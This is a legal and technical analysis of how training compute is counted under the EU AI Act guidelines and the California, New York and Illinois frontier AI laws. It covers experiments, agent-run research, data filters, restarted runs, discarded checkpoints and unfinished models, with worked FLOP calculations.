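The billion-parameter filter adds compute equal to 0.3% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Hugging Face's actual filter used even less. It took about 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which is no more than 2.1 x 10^22 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed. A filter adds more compute if the developer uses a large model to read the whole corpus. This table shows the calculations, including two hypothetical cases at a scale that a large company could afford.

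| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 RegMix proxies | 3 x 10^18 | Under 0.0001% | Counts if a program sets the mixture |
| One SmolLM3 data trial, 100 billion tokens | 1.8 x 10^21 | 0.02% | Excluded as a human lesson |
| 500 proxies with 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens each | 3 x 10^23 | 3% | Depends on who sets the mixture |
| Training a 1-billion-parameter filter, 10 billion tokens | 6 x 10^19 | 0.0006% | Probably excluded as auxiliary |
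| Running that filter over 15 trillion tokens | 3 x 10^22 | 0.3% | Probably counts |
| Running a 70-billion-parameter filter over the same text | 2.1 x 10^24 | 21% | Probably counts |

For a finished run of 6 x 10^24 FLOP, a filter would need about 130 billion parameters to push the total past 10^25 FLOP by itself. This is one reason developers have a large model grade a sample and then train a small model to imitate it. The smaller items in the table are also far below the 30% error the European Commission tolerates, so a provider that forgot them would still have an acceptable estimate.

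The filter's run doesn't count towards the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, because scoring web pages doesn't update the new model's parameters.

### Experiments run by AI agents

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says there is broad agreement that an AI agent must be able to process input from its environment and act on the result, for example by calling other software. An agent doing research might propose an experiment, write the code, launch the trial runs, read the error curves and decide what to try next. If the agent finds an improvement this way, it is unclear whether a human has learnt a lesson.

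In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. The relevant factor for a legal count is how much experimental compute such agents control.

The argument for counting agent-run experiments rests on the word "humans". The Commission could have excluded all compute that helps only through lessons or general knowledge, but it specified that humans must do the learning. When an agent reads the results and changes the training recipe, the improvement reaches the model through a chain of computations, so the agent's conclusions are the same kind of thing as the output of the regression in RegMix, only more elaborate.

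The opposing argument is that an agent is a research tool. Engineers have long used software to plot results and search for the best setting, and they still learn from its output. The Commission's example of "exploratory research projects" doesn't depend on who writes the code. As with the scripted sweep, it would be odd to count identical trials differently depending on who ran them. This would be even odder for failed trials, because a person's failed trial is excluded from the total, while an agent's might count because it

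steered the agent towards the experiment that worked.

Suppose an agent trains 200 one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, using 1.2 x 10^23 FLOP in total, and finds a better learning-rate decay schedule. If an engineer reads its report, understands why the schedule helps and decides to adopt it, the exclusion should still apply, because the compute affected the finished model only through what a person learnt. If the agent edits the training code and launches the large run itself, the exclusion's wording no longer fits. Even if someone reads the logs a month later, the improvement has already reached the model. The case is harder if an engineer approves the change after reading a one-line summary. The provider can argue that a human learnt that the schedule works, while a regulator can argue that the human learnt only that the agent recommended it.

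Agents, unlike human researchers, also use compute to plan and interpret experiments. An agent with 100 billion parameters that processes a trillion tokens doing this uses about 2 x 10^23 FLOP. If its work improves the model without a human drawing lessons from it in between, the general rule seems to cover this compute as well as the trial runs. If the developer later trains the new model on private text that the agent wrote during this work, that text is synthetic data, and the compute used to generate it counts under paragraph 120 regardless of what anyone learnt from it.

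A developer currently has a reason to keep a person, at least on paper, reviewing its agents' results before they change the training recipe. The European Commission already expects providers to document the assumptions behind their estimates. For agent-run experiments, a useful record would show who read the results before the large run began, what that person concluded, and whether the recipe changed because of that conclusion.

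## What do the US state laws say about experiments?

California's law covers the subject in two sentences. New York and Illinois have since copied them almost word for word, so most of what follows about California applies in all three states. None of the US state laws has a counterpart to Annex A.1's general rule and list of exclusions.

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from the now-revoked Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which imposed federal reporting duties above that level, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models have crossed it so far and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

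### California's two sentences

California defines a "frontier model" in section 22757.11(i) of its Business and Professions Code, which the legislature added through SB 53 in 2025. In the copy kept by AGORA, a database of AI laws, paragraph 1 defines it as a foundation model "trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Under paragraph 2, the operation count "shall include" the compute used in the "original training run". It must also include the compute for later changes that the developer makes to a preceding foundation model, which the paragraph lists as "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

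Neither paragraph mentions experiments, hyperparameter sweeps, ablations or failed runs. Unlike the EU guidelines, the definition allows no margin of error. California's wording covers integer operations more explicitly. A developer can do part of its training in integer arithmetic, which a strict count of FLOP would miss.

A hypothetical developer used 6 x 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 10^25 to post-train it. Before the large run, the developer used 2 x 10^25 on proxy models and ablations. It later used another 2 x 10^25 on fifty trials to choose a post-training recipe. Each trial fine-tuned the finished base model in a different way, and the released model uses none of the resulting weights. The runs that produced the released weights total 7 x 10^25 operations. All the work totals 1.1 x 10^26, which is over the threshold.

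### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the only compute that counts is from the original training run and whatever the developer later did to the resulting weights. The model in the example therefore stays at 7 x 10^25 and is not a frontier model.

The wording of paragraph 1 supports this because, like the EU's Article 51(2), it counts the computation used to train the model in question, and a sweep trains other models. Paragraph 2 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, while a project with three hundred trial models has hundreds of runs. The other items in paragraph 2 are changes to a model that already exists. Courts usually read a catch-all phrase like "other material modifications" as covering only things similar to the items before it, and choosing a learning rate for a future run doesn't modify any model.

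The California, New York and Illinois laws all use a plain "include" in their compute definitions, but each uses explicitly open-ended wording elsewhere. California's SB 53 also sets up a public computing cluster that must "include, but not be limited to" certain features, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York's law has similar words in its section on rulemaking, and Illinois's has them in its rules on audits. This difference is only modest evidence for the narrow reading, because drafters often use the two phrases interchangeably.

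### The broad reading

The argument for a broader count also rests on the word "include". In ordinary legal usage, a list after "include" gives examples or a minimum, so leaving something off the list doesn't exclude it. California's drafters used "means" where they wanted a complete definition, as they did for "deploy" and "critical safety incident". Paragraph 2 may therefore set only a minimum, and how far the count extends would then depend on what "trained using" covers.

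Under that wording, a developer that runs hundreds of trials to find the recipe for one model arguably uses all that computation to train it. The neighbouring definition of a frontier developer may support this reading. It refers to computing power that a person has used, or intends to use, "to train the frontier model", and "to" can mean "for the purpose of". On this reading, the training compute in the example is 1.1 x 10^26 operations.

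But an open list doesn't have to include every experiment. There is a good case for counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, because the model learns from the data directly and a developer could hardly train the model without generating it. (The narrow reading leaves this compute out, so the same data can count in the EU but not in California.) The case is much weaker for an ablation that leads engineers to drop a layer. California's law gives no principle for separating the two, so a court that adopted the broad reading would have to supply one. It might end up with something like the EU's exclusion for what people learn from experiments, a rule California's legislature never voted on.

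The post-training trials are harder to leave out than the proxies and ablations. Each of the fifty was literally fine-tuning that the developer applied to a preceding foundation model. Paragraph 2 covers "any" such fine-tuning and does not require that the developer keep the resulting model. Including the trials but not the earlier experiments brings the example's total to 9 x 10^25.

The developer would answer that each trial produced a separate model with its own compute total. That seems the better view, since otherwise the total for each of the fifty trial models would have to include the computation used for the other forty-nine. Still, a regulator who wanted to count these trials could cite the words of the statute, but it could not do so for a sweep before pre-training.

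### What the legislature wanted

California's legislature wanted to track "the very most advanced" AI systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, according to the findings at the start of SB 53. This purpose gives some support both to excluding experiments and to counting them. One reason to exclude failed experiments is that they don't make a model more advanced. But a successful experiment may let the developer reach the same capability with a smaller final run, so a count that ignores experiments can understate how advanced the model is.

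The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that more efficient training could undermine the threshold by reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. The legislature responded by having the California Department of Technology review the definitions every year. It also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually require further legislation. Because the legislature expects to miss some models and return to them later, it has less need for a broad count now.

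The instructions for the yearly review are the best evidence of the kind of rule the legislature had in mind. Under section 22757.14, the Department must consider three things about any definition it recommends:

- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it;
- how complicated that determination is, with simpler ones preferred;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

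These instructions concern future changes to the definitions, so they don't determine how a court should interpret the current one. But they favour the narrow reading on most points. An outsider who learns a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the final run's compute with the six-operations formula, but usually only the company knows how many trial models it trained. A developer also knows roughly how large the run will be before pre-training begins, but probably not how many post-training trials it will need.

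The broad reading is simpler for a developer with a single project, which could add up all the compute its cluster used without separating experiments from final runs. It is no longer simpler when several models share the same experiments, because SB 53 provides no method for dividing that compute among them.

The narrow reading is more likely to be right. The text somewhat favors it, the purpose doesn't clearly favor a broader one, and it better fits the preference for simple, verifiable determinations. A developer could reasonably rely on it for sweeps, proxies and ablations before pre-training, but should be less confident about private synthetic data, where "trained using" is a more natural description.

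### New York's changing definition

New York's first bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, used a different definition when it was introduced on 27 March 2025. Under its main definition, a frontier model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a "compute cost" of more than $100 million. California had combined the same two conditions in SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

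The first RAISE bill defined compute cost as the cost of "compute used in training a model", at average US cloud prices when training began. It required large developers to report the total compute cost of their frontier models to the attorney general every year. The maximum penalty for violating the transparency rules was 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones, so a developer that included its experiments would have raised its own maximum fine.

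The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both houses passed as S6953-B, defined compute cost more narrowly than earlier versions, as the cost of compute used in "the final training run of a model". It also set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, in place of the earlier percentage penalties.

The narrower wording could have decided whether the law applied. At 50% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.8 x 10^18 operations in an hour. Assuming a price of $2 an hour, the 7 x 10^25 operations that produced the released weights in the example cost about $79 million, and all 1.1 x 10^26 operations cost about $124 million. If training a model includes experimenting for it, the model meets the cost test in the first bill. It does not meet the test in S6953-B, which excludes the cost of the experiments.

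But the phrase "final training run" applied only to the dollar cost. The count of 10^26 operations was a separate condition in both bills, and neither limited it to the final run. The bill referred to 10^26 operations "the compute cost of which" exceeds $100 million. Here "which" more naturally means the model, since the bill defined compute cost as the cost of training a model. If it meant the operations, one could argue that only those of the final run count, because the bill measured only their cost.

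In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment that repealed the text of S6953-B before it took effect and replaced it with a new article. The new article omits the compute-cost test, which contained the phrase "final training run." It uses California's wording to define a frontier model, including the sentence on the original training run and later modifications.

New York's removal of its earlier exclusion for experiments doesn't prove the broad reading, under which experiments must now count. The exclusion applied only to a price, never to the number of operations. The legislature also replaced the entire article, and much of the new text follows California's, including its findings and its definitions of catastrophic risk and foundation model. The most likely explanation for the new compute definition is that New York wanted its law to match California's.

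The earlier change, from "training a model" to "the final training run", is slightly better evidence for a broad count. The drafters would have had little reason to make it unless they thought that compute "used in training a model" might extend beyond the final run. But they may only have wanted to remove a doubt. The current law has a similar phrase, "trained using", but different people, in California, wrote it.

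New York's legislators could have excluded experiments with the phrase "final training run", but they didn't use it in the current definition. The phrase would have been ambiguous too, since people could argue about whether reinforcement learning is part of the final training run or comes after it. California's list removes that doubt by naming reinforcement learning.

### Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its compute definition, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's word for word except for a cross-reference, which reads "described in this definition" instead of "described in paragraph (1)". A Senate amendment of May 2026, published by the Illinois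 General Assembly, already contained the sentence on what the count includes.

| Text | Operations | What the count must include | Compute-cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first bill (March 2025) | More than 10^26 | Not stated | Over $100 million, for compute "used in training a model" |
| New York, S6953-B (passed 2025, repealed) | More than 10^26 | Not stated | Over $100 million, for "the final training run" |
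| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Original run and later modifications | None |
| New York, amended law (2026) | More than 10^26 | Same as California | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 | Same as California | None |

Lawyers advising companies on the Illinois law stay close to its wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the count as "inclusive of" the original run and later modifications, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* uses "includes". Neither summary adds "only", so neither commits to the narrow reading.

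The definition of a frontier developer differs more. California and New York require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Illinois refers to a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". (What it means to initiate training is a separate question, for models that a developer never finishes.)

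The difference could matter to a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model. Suppose the original training took 1.2 x 10^26 operations and the company adds 10^23. The modified model's total includes the original run, so it is a frontier model in all three states. In California and New York the company isn't a frontier developer, because it used only 10^23 operations itself. Illinois's definition is less clear that the person must have done the computing, so a regulator might argue that the company trains a model whose total meets the specifications.

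The May amendment would have dealt with this. An unaffiliated company that modified a frontier model would have been covered only if it met the definition's requirements for its own version, and the original developer would not have been responsible for versions made by others. The final act has neither provision. In California, business groups including the state Chamber of Commerce had asked for similar protection for original developers, but SB 53 became law without it.

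### Who could settle the question

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025 doesn't settle whether experiments count. It restates the 10^26 test but leaves out the sentence on what the count includes, and it doesn't discuss experiments or failed runs. It would be weak evidence on such a fine point anyway, because it describes SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", which is a speed rather than an amount of compute.

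An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The legislature removed that power and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role. The Department must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It could use them to propose wording on experiments, but only the legislature can add it to the law. If the legislature doesn't, a court may have to decide whether experiments count when the state seeks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that published no report because it thought its model was below the threshold.

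New York's regulator has more power. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The New York State Senate's text also lets the office decide what information large frontier developers must include in the disclosure statements they file with it. The office could ask for separate totals for final runs and experiments before deciding whether it needs a rule. If it then adopted a rule counting experiments, a developer could challenge the rule as going beyond the statute, and the office would rely on the statute's word "include" to defend it.

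Auditors in Illinois may face the problem before a court does. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, including whether they published a transparency report for each frontier model they deployed. An auditor can't check that without knowing how the company decided which of its models were above 10^26. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, so its counting method could become public even if no regulator asks for it.

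California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. But a federal executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models left it to the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring.

States don't have to follow each other's interpretations either, though a court in one state may find another state's interpretation persuasive. If New York's office adopted a rule that counted experiments and California's courts chose the narrow reading, the model in the example would be a frontier model in New York but not in California, even though both laws use the same two sentences.

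## Do restarted runs and discarded checkpoints count?

The state laws count the compute used for a model's "original training run", which suggests a single run with a clear beginning and end. But large runs often stop and restart, and some of the training does not carry over to the finished model. Whether that lost training counts depends largely on how the team restarts the run.

### Why runs stop and how they continue

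Hardware faults routinely interrupt training runs. According to Erben and colleagues, something fails about every 30 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a chip failed about every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3. Cloud companies also rent out spare machines that they can take back at short notice. Marin, an open research project that publishes its training records, started training its 32-billion-parameter model on such machines. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the interruptions as predictable and the recovery as nearly automatic.

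Training can also go wrong when the hardware is working. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, may rise suddenly. It often soon falls back, but sometimes the model never recovers. Software bugs can be harder to notice because the loss may look normal. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a bug in SmolLM3's training that the team noticed only because the model scored worse on tests than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage.

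A team can continue in four ways:

- It can resume from a checkpoint saved at the moment the run stopped, and lose no training. This is usual when the stop was planned, for example to move to other machines.
- It can roll back to an older checkpoint and replay the steps since then, either exactly as before or with a change such as skipping some data.
- It can restart from scratch, with fresh random weights.
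- It can make a warm start, which means launching a new run, perhaps with a different design, from the weights of the abandoned one.

Rollbacks after hardware faults usually discard little training, because on average they lose only half the time between two checkpoints. If a chip fails every three hours and the team saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, each failure loses about five minutes of training out of 180, or 3%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation in Llama 3's training by only 1%. A rollback after a bug can discard far more, because the team may take days to notice the problem.

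### Weights that carry over

A model's final weights are its starting weights plus every update that training made and nobody later undid:

final weights = starting weights + update 1 + update 2 + ... + update n

When a team resumes from a checkpoint, the compute for all the earlier updates still counts, because paragraph 119 of the EU guidelines includes compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The provider only has to add up the compute from each part of the run. If the number of chips changes along the way, paragraph 128 lets the provider apply the hardware formula to each period separately and add the results.

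Deleting checkpoints doesn't change the count. For its earlier 8-billion-parameter model, Marin kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps and deleted the more frequent temporary ones as it saved new ones. The model's total of 12.75 trillion tokens includes all the training that produced both kinds.

Under paragraph 121, if a developer creates a model by "integrating pre-existing model weights", for example to initialise it (a warm start), the compute that trained those weights also counts. Otherwise a developer could reset its total to zero at any time by stopping a run and launching a new one from the last checkpoint.

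Marin's 32B model began with a design similar to Llama 3's, but after about 70,000 steps its loss spikes became persistent, and limiting the size of updates didn't stop them. From step 80,000, Marin rebuilt the records kept by the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into updates, and then switched to another optimiser. Neither worked for long. The team then adopted a design with QK-Norm, a component that stabilises the model's attention layers, and gave it a warm start by using the old weights. The loss jumped but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

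The last stage of training is the cooldown, in which developers gradually lower the learning rate and often add better data. The team's first cooldown accidentally included questions from GSM8K, a maths test for evaluating models, and the data were badly shuffled. The team therefore went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole stage with cleaner data. The FLOP figures below come from applying the six-operations formula to Marin's token counts.

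| Stage of Marin 32B | Tokens | FLOP | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, to step 80,000 | 2.679 trillion | 5.1 x 10^23 | Reused |
| Attempts to rescue it | About 0.02 trillion | About 4 x 10^21 | Discarded |
| QK-Norm design, to step 160,000 | 2.684 trillion | 5.2 x 10^23 | Reused |
| First cooldown | 1.074 trillion | 2.1 x 10^23 | Discarded |
| Second cooldown | 1.074 trillion | 2.1 x 10^23 | Released |

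Marin's published total is about 6.437 trillion tokens, or 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP. It includes the first design's training, as paragraph 121 would require, and leaves out the rescue attempts and the first cooldown. Including everything would give 1.4 x 10^24 FLOP, which is 17% more.

Paragraph 121 has no discount for reusing only part of an old model, as Marin arguably did, since the new design's attention layers had to relearn their task. A discount would also be hard to calculate, because the backward passes that trained the surviving layers ran through the whole network. Those layers therefore have no separate compute total.

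Paragraph 121 also covers merging and averaging. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 9.5 trillion tokens, then continues training in three separate branches of 0.5 trillion tokens each. If it keeps the best branch and discards the other two, the compute that produced the final weights is 6.0 x 10^24 FLOP. If it averages all three, every branch counts and the total rises to 6.6 x 10^24 FLOP, although the developer used the same amount of compute in both cases. The initial training shared by the branches should count only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, because the developer performed it only once.

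SmolLM3 is a merge of this kind. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the company averaged several checkpoints from the end of post-training, then merged that average, weighted at 90%, with a checkpoint from an earlier stage, weighted at 10%. The later checkpoints were probably trained from the earlier one, in which case its compute was already in the total. If it had come from a separate run, all of that run's compute up to the checkpoint would count, not just 10% of it.

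When a developer combines several separately trained models into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the training compute of the largest. In their example of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, this rule gives a total of 10^25 FLOP, while the most natural reading of paragraph 121 gives 10^26. They concede that developers could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this.

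### Updates that a rollback erases

Rolled-back training is harder to classify. The chips computed and applied the updates, but the team then restored the older weights, so the finished model doesn't include those updates. Paragraph 119 doesn't make clear whether "the model" means the model as it existed during training or the finished model. The erased updates were parameter updates in the model only on the first reading.

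The argument for counting them is that they were part of the training in the ordinary sense of the word. Paragraph 131 multiplies the operations in one pass by the number of passes "made during training", and the chips made the passes that the rollback erased. The European Commission also counts repeated tokens. For a sample model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, its calculation uses the full 10 trillion. But every repetition in that example helped shape the final weights, so it doesn't show whether training that a team discards and repeats also counts.

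The argument for leaving out lost steps is stronger when a hardware fault caused the restart. Under the general rule, compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, and an erased update contributed nothing. The replayed steps do the work that the lost steps would have done, so including both counts the same progress twice. The Commission already excludes the recomputation of activations to save memory, and replaying steps after a chip failure is similar. The exclusion for human lessons doesn't fit here, because nobody learns anything about the model from a routine restart. Many restarts are automatic, and *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), from an Argonne National Laboratory training course, covers automatic restarts.

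Human error can also cause a small rollback. Marin's *Tootsie 8B rewarm v1 ("adept-phoenix")* records that one run of the 8B model started from a slightly earlier checkpoint because its operator had "messed" up the previous one. This is legally similar to a hardware fault, since the lost steps did not contribute to the finished model.

Whether training discarded after a loss spike counts may depend, as with a hyperparameter sweep, on whether a person or a program responds to the spike. The provider can leave the discarded training out of the total if engineers study it and decide to lower the learning rate, but it seems to count if a program detects the spike, returns to an earlier checkpoint and skips the data that seemed to cause it.

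Some steps use compute without changing the weights. During the 32B run, Marin switched on a setting that skips any update much larger than the recent average. The chips still perform the forward and backward passes for a skipped step. On a strict reading, that compute doesn't contribute to a parameter update. But Marin calculates its token totals from the number of steps, so those totals include skipped steps. A provider would gain little by separating out the skipped steps.

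### Runs that leave no weights behind

Hugging Face discarded about 1 trillion tokens of training when it restarted SmolLM3 from scratch. It was training the 3-billion-parameter model on 384 H100 chips when it noticed poor test results. The team had split the model's weights between pairs of chips to fit them in memory, and had given both chips in a pair the same random seed. The two halves therefore started with correlated values, which made training less efficient. The team found and fixed the bug within a day before restarting.

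The abandoned run used about 1.8 x 10^22 FLOP, or 9% of the finished run's 2.0 x 10^23 (calculated with the six-operations formula). The team reused the abandoned run's data and design and the corrected code, but not the weights. In July 2025 the company announced that it had trained the model on 11.2 trillion tokens over 24 days, without mentioning the restart. Its playbook, published that October, lists 46,080 chip-hours for the restart and debugging, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

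In the EU, training on the abandoned trillion tokens probably doesn't count. It updated weights that the released model never used, and it helped only because engineers discovered the bug. Marin's first cooldown probably doesn't count for the same reason. The team took from it a better way to shuffle data and a warning about its stored files. Erben and colleagues would also leave out discarded branches.

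The recital's test of intent supports counting restarted runs and discarded checkpoints. It fits this run better than it fits an ablation, because Hugging Face expected the run to produce the model it would release. If a developer trains three branches and keeps the best, a regulator might also compare the other two to the 90 rejected synthetic samples in the Commission's example. But paragraph 120 covers only synthetic data, and paragraph 121 covers only weights that go into the model.

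A developer could also carry over much of what an abandoned model can do without reusing its weights, by training the next model to imitate the abandoned run's last checkpoint. The abandoned run is then the training of a parent model, which the provider can leave out of the new model's training compute. If the next model instead started from that checkpoint's weights, all of the checkpoint's training would count.

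### The "original training run" in the US laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws count compute used for the original training run, whether or not it contributed to the finished model. A run that stops and resumes is still one run. Replayed steps probably count too, because the chips performed both the lost steps and their replacements for that run. A provider can probably leave replayed work out of its EU total but should include it in its California total, which is the reverse of the position on private synthetic data.

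The laws contrast the "original" training run with "subsequent" changes to a model, so the natural meaning of "original" is the run that first produced that model's weights. When a developer abandons a first attempt and restarts from scratch, as SmolLM3's did, the original run on that meaning is the second attempt. On the broad reading, there is a stronger case for including the abandoned attempt than for including a sweep, because the developer was trying to train the model itself.

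If a new run starts from the weights of an abandoned checkpoint (a warm start), both runs count. If the checkpoint was already a foundation model, the new run is a material modification of it. If the checkpoint was too unfinished to be a foundation model, the two runs together are the original training run.

The state laws have no error margin, so even a small amount of replayed work could put a model over the threshold. A run that needed 9.7 x 10^25 operations and replayed 5% of them used 1.02 x 10^26 in all, which would make the model a frontier model.

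### How the estimate can decide the answer

A provider may settle these questions without noticing when it chooses a formula. Paragraphs 123 and 124 of the EU guidelines let it estimate compute from either its hardware or the model's architecture. The hardware-based estimate includes replayed work if the formula's "total duration of use" covers the whole job. For the architecture-based six-operations formula, developers often take the token count from the finished model's last step number, which leaves out everything they discarded.

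Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 5,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

| Case | Tokens processed | Duration | FLOP, surviving tokens only | FLOP, whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 10 trillion | 35.1 days | 6.0 x 10^24 | 6.0 x 10^24 |
| 0.5 trillion tokens replayed | 10.5 trillion | 36.9 days | 6.0 x 10^24 | 6.3 x 10^24 |
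| Restart after 1 trillion tokens | 11 trillion | 38.6 days | 6.0 x 10^24 | 6.6 x 10^24 |

Either formula can include or exclude the replayed work, depending on the inputs. A provider that enters all 10.5 trillion tokens in the six-operations formula gets 6.3 x 10^24. It can also leave the replayed work out of the hardware formula, perhaps by accident, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second. If the provider divides only the 10 trillion surviving tokens by the full 36.9 days, utilisation comes out at 38.1% instead of 40%, and the total falls to 6.0 x 10^24.

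Idle chips cause the opposite error. If the cluster waits two days for repairs and the provider counts those days at 40% utilisation, the provider adds 3.4 x 10^23 FLOP that no chip performed. Paragraph 126 specifies the average utilisation over the whole duration of use, which would correct this only if the provider also measures the idle time.

SmolLM3's published figures show how much these choices matter. The announcement gives 24 days of training, while the playbook gives 30 days for the main run, including some downtime. At the team's target of 30% utilisation, 24 days gives 2.4 x 10^23 FLOP and 30 days gives 3.0 x 10^23. The six-operations formula gives 2.0 x 10^23. Adding the restart and debugging hours to the 30-day figure at the same rate brings it to 3.4 x 10^23. Using 30 days instead of 24 adds about three times as much compute as counting the abandoned trillion tokens.

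Such differences are common. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and reveals less about a company's techniques. They also advise ignoring discarded branches, which is hard to do with this method because, as they acknowledge, hardware totals don't show which technique used the compute. A provider can exclude a restart from scratch by leaving out that job's hours, but to exclude rollbacks it also needs a record of which steps it replayed.

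Under paragraph 123, an estimate is acceptable if the provider judges it accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. For a reported 6.0 x 10^24, the true total could be between 4.2 and 7.8 x 10^24. The 5% and 10% gaps in the table are well within this range. The difference would exceed the margin only if the developer lost more than 3 trillion tokens' worth of training, as it would if it abandoned a run after 7 trillion tokens.

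But the margin doesn't determine what belongs in the total. The European Commission allows it because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete, and a provider that has logged every rollback doesn't have that problem. The margin also doesn't move the 10^25 threshold. If the training that survived rollbacks took 9.8 x 10^24 FLOP and the team replayed 5% of it, the whole job took 1.03 x 10^25. Each figure is within 30% of the other, but only the second is over the threshold. A provider that reports the lower figure should record how much replayed work it left out and why.

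## Can an unfinished or unreleased model bring its developer under the law?

An abandoned training run may create legal duties for the developer even if the run's compute doesn't count toward another model's total. These duties can begin before the developer finishes a model, and may apply even if it never does.

Suppose a company plans to train its first very large model with 2 x 10^26 operations, but abandons the run a tenth of the way through, at 2 x 10^25, and releases nothing. None of its models passed the 10^26 threshold in the state laws, though the company set out to build one that would. The unfinished model had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25.

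### Starting a run in California

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to meet the 10^26 definition. The company in the example seems to meet both conditions on the day it launches the run, when it has used almost no compute.

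SB 53's definition of a frontier model is in the past tense and covers only a model that "was trained using" that much compute. No such model existed on launch day, and because of the cancellation, none will. On a strict reading, the company started training something that never became a frontier model, so it was never a frontier developer.

But the strict reading gives the words "intends to use" almost no effect. If a model must already have passed 10^26 operations, whoever trained it has normally used that much compute. The words would matter only in unusual cases, such as when a company takes another developer's finished frontier model and starts adding 10^26 operations of its own. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. The instructions for California's yearly review also favour definitions that let developers know their status before training begins. The better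 view is that the company became a frontier developer when it launched the run.

A company that has reserved the chips and approved the budget intends to use the compute, but that plan isn't enough by itself because the company hasn't initiated any training. Whether running proxy models and sweeps counts as initiating training depends on what "trained using" covers, which is disputed. Training starts with the original run on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading the first small trial might start it months earlier, perhaps before anyone has decided how large the final model will be. This is another argument for the narrow reading, since a company can tell from its logs when it launched the large run but not which experiment began a particular model.

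A regulator could usually prove the company's intention from its technical plans. If the launch settings specify a dense model with a trillion parameters and a schedule of 33 trillion tokens, the six-operations formula gives about 2 x 10^26 operations. A company might instead schedule 9 x 10^25 operations and keep the option to continue. It would then become a frontier developer only when it decided to pass the threshold, although a regulator might suspect that it had planned to do so from the start.

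If the company cancels the run, it probably stops being a frontier developer, because it has used too little compute to qualify and no longer intends to use more. It would remain liable for any violation it committed during the run. If the company only pauses the run to fix a bug, it remains a frontier developer because it still intends to use the full amount.

This question matters mainly for a company's first run above the threshold, because a company that has already trained one frontier model is a frontier developer whether or not it finishes or releases the next one.

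### Duties when there is no frontier model

Most duties in SB 53 concern a developer's frontier models, so they have little to apply to when a run is cancelled. For example, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving it to outside testers mainly for evaluation doesn't count.

The framework, the published plan for managing catastrophic risk, is different because large developers must have one whether or not they deploy anything. It must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. If the company's revenue makes it a large developer, it should have a framework in place when it launches the run. The company could argue that a framework can't apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, but people can write safety procedures in advance, and protection against theft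 should start before the run's compute passes 10^26 operations.

The duty to report incidents is less likely to apply to an unfinished model. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require reports about other foundation models, which seem to include a model stopped at 2 x 10^25 operations. Training that model could make the company a frontier developer without making the model a frontier model for incident reporting, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to what the person intends and the incident provision doesn't.

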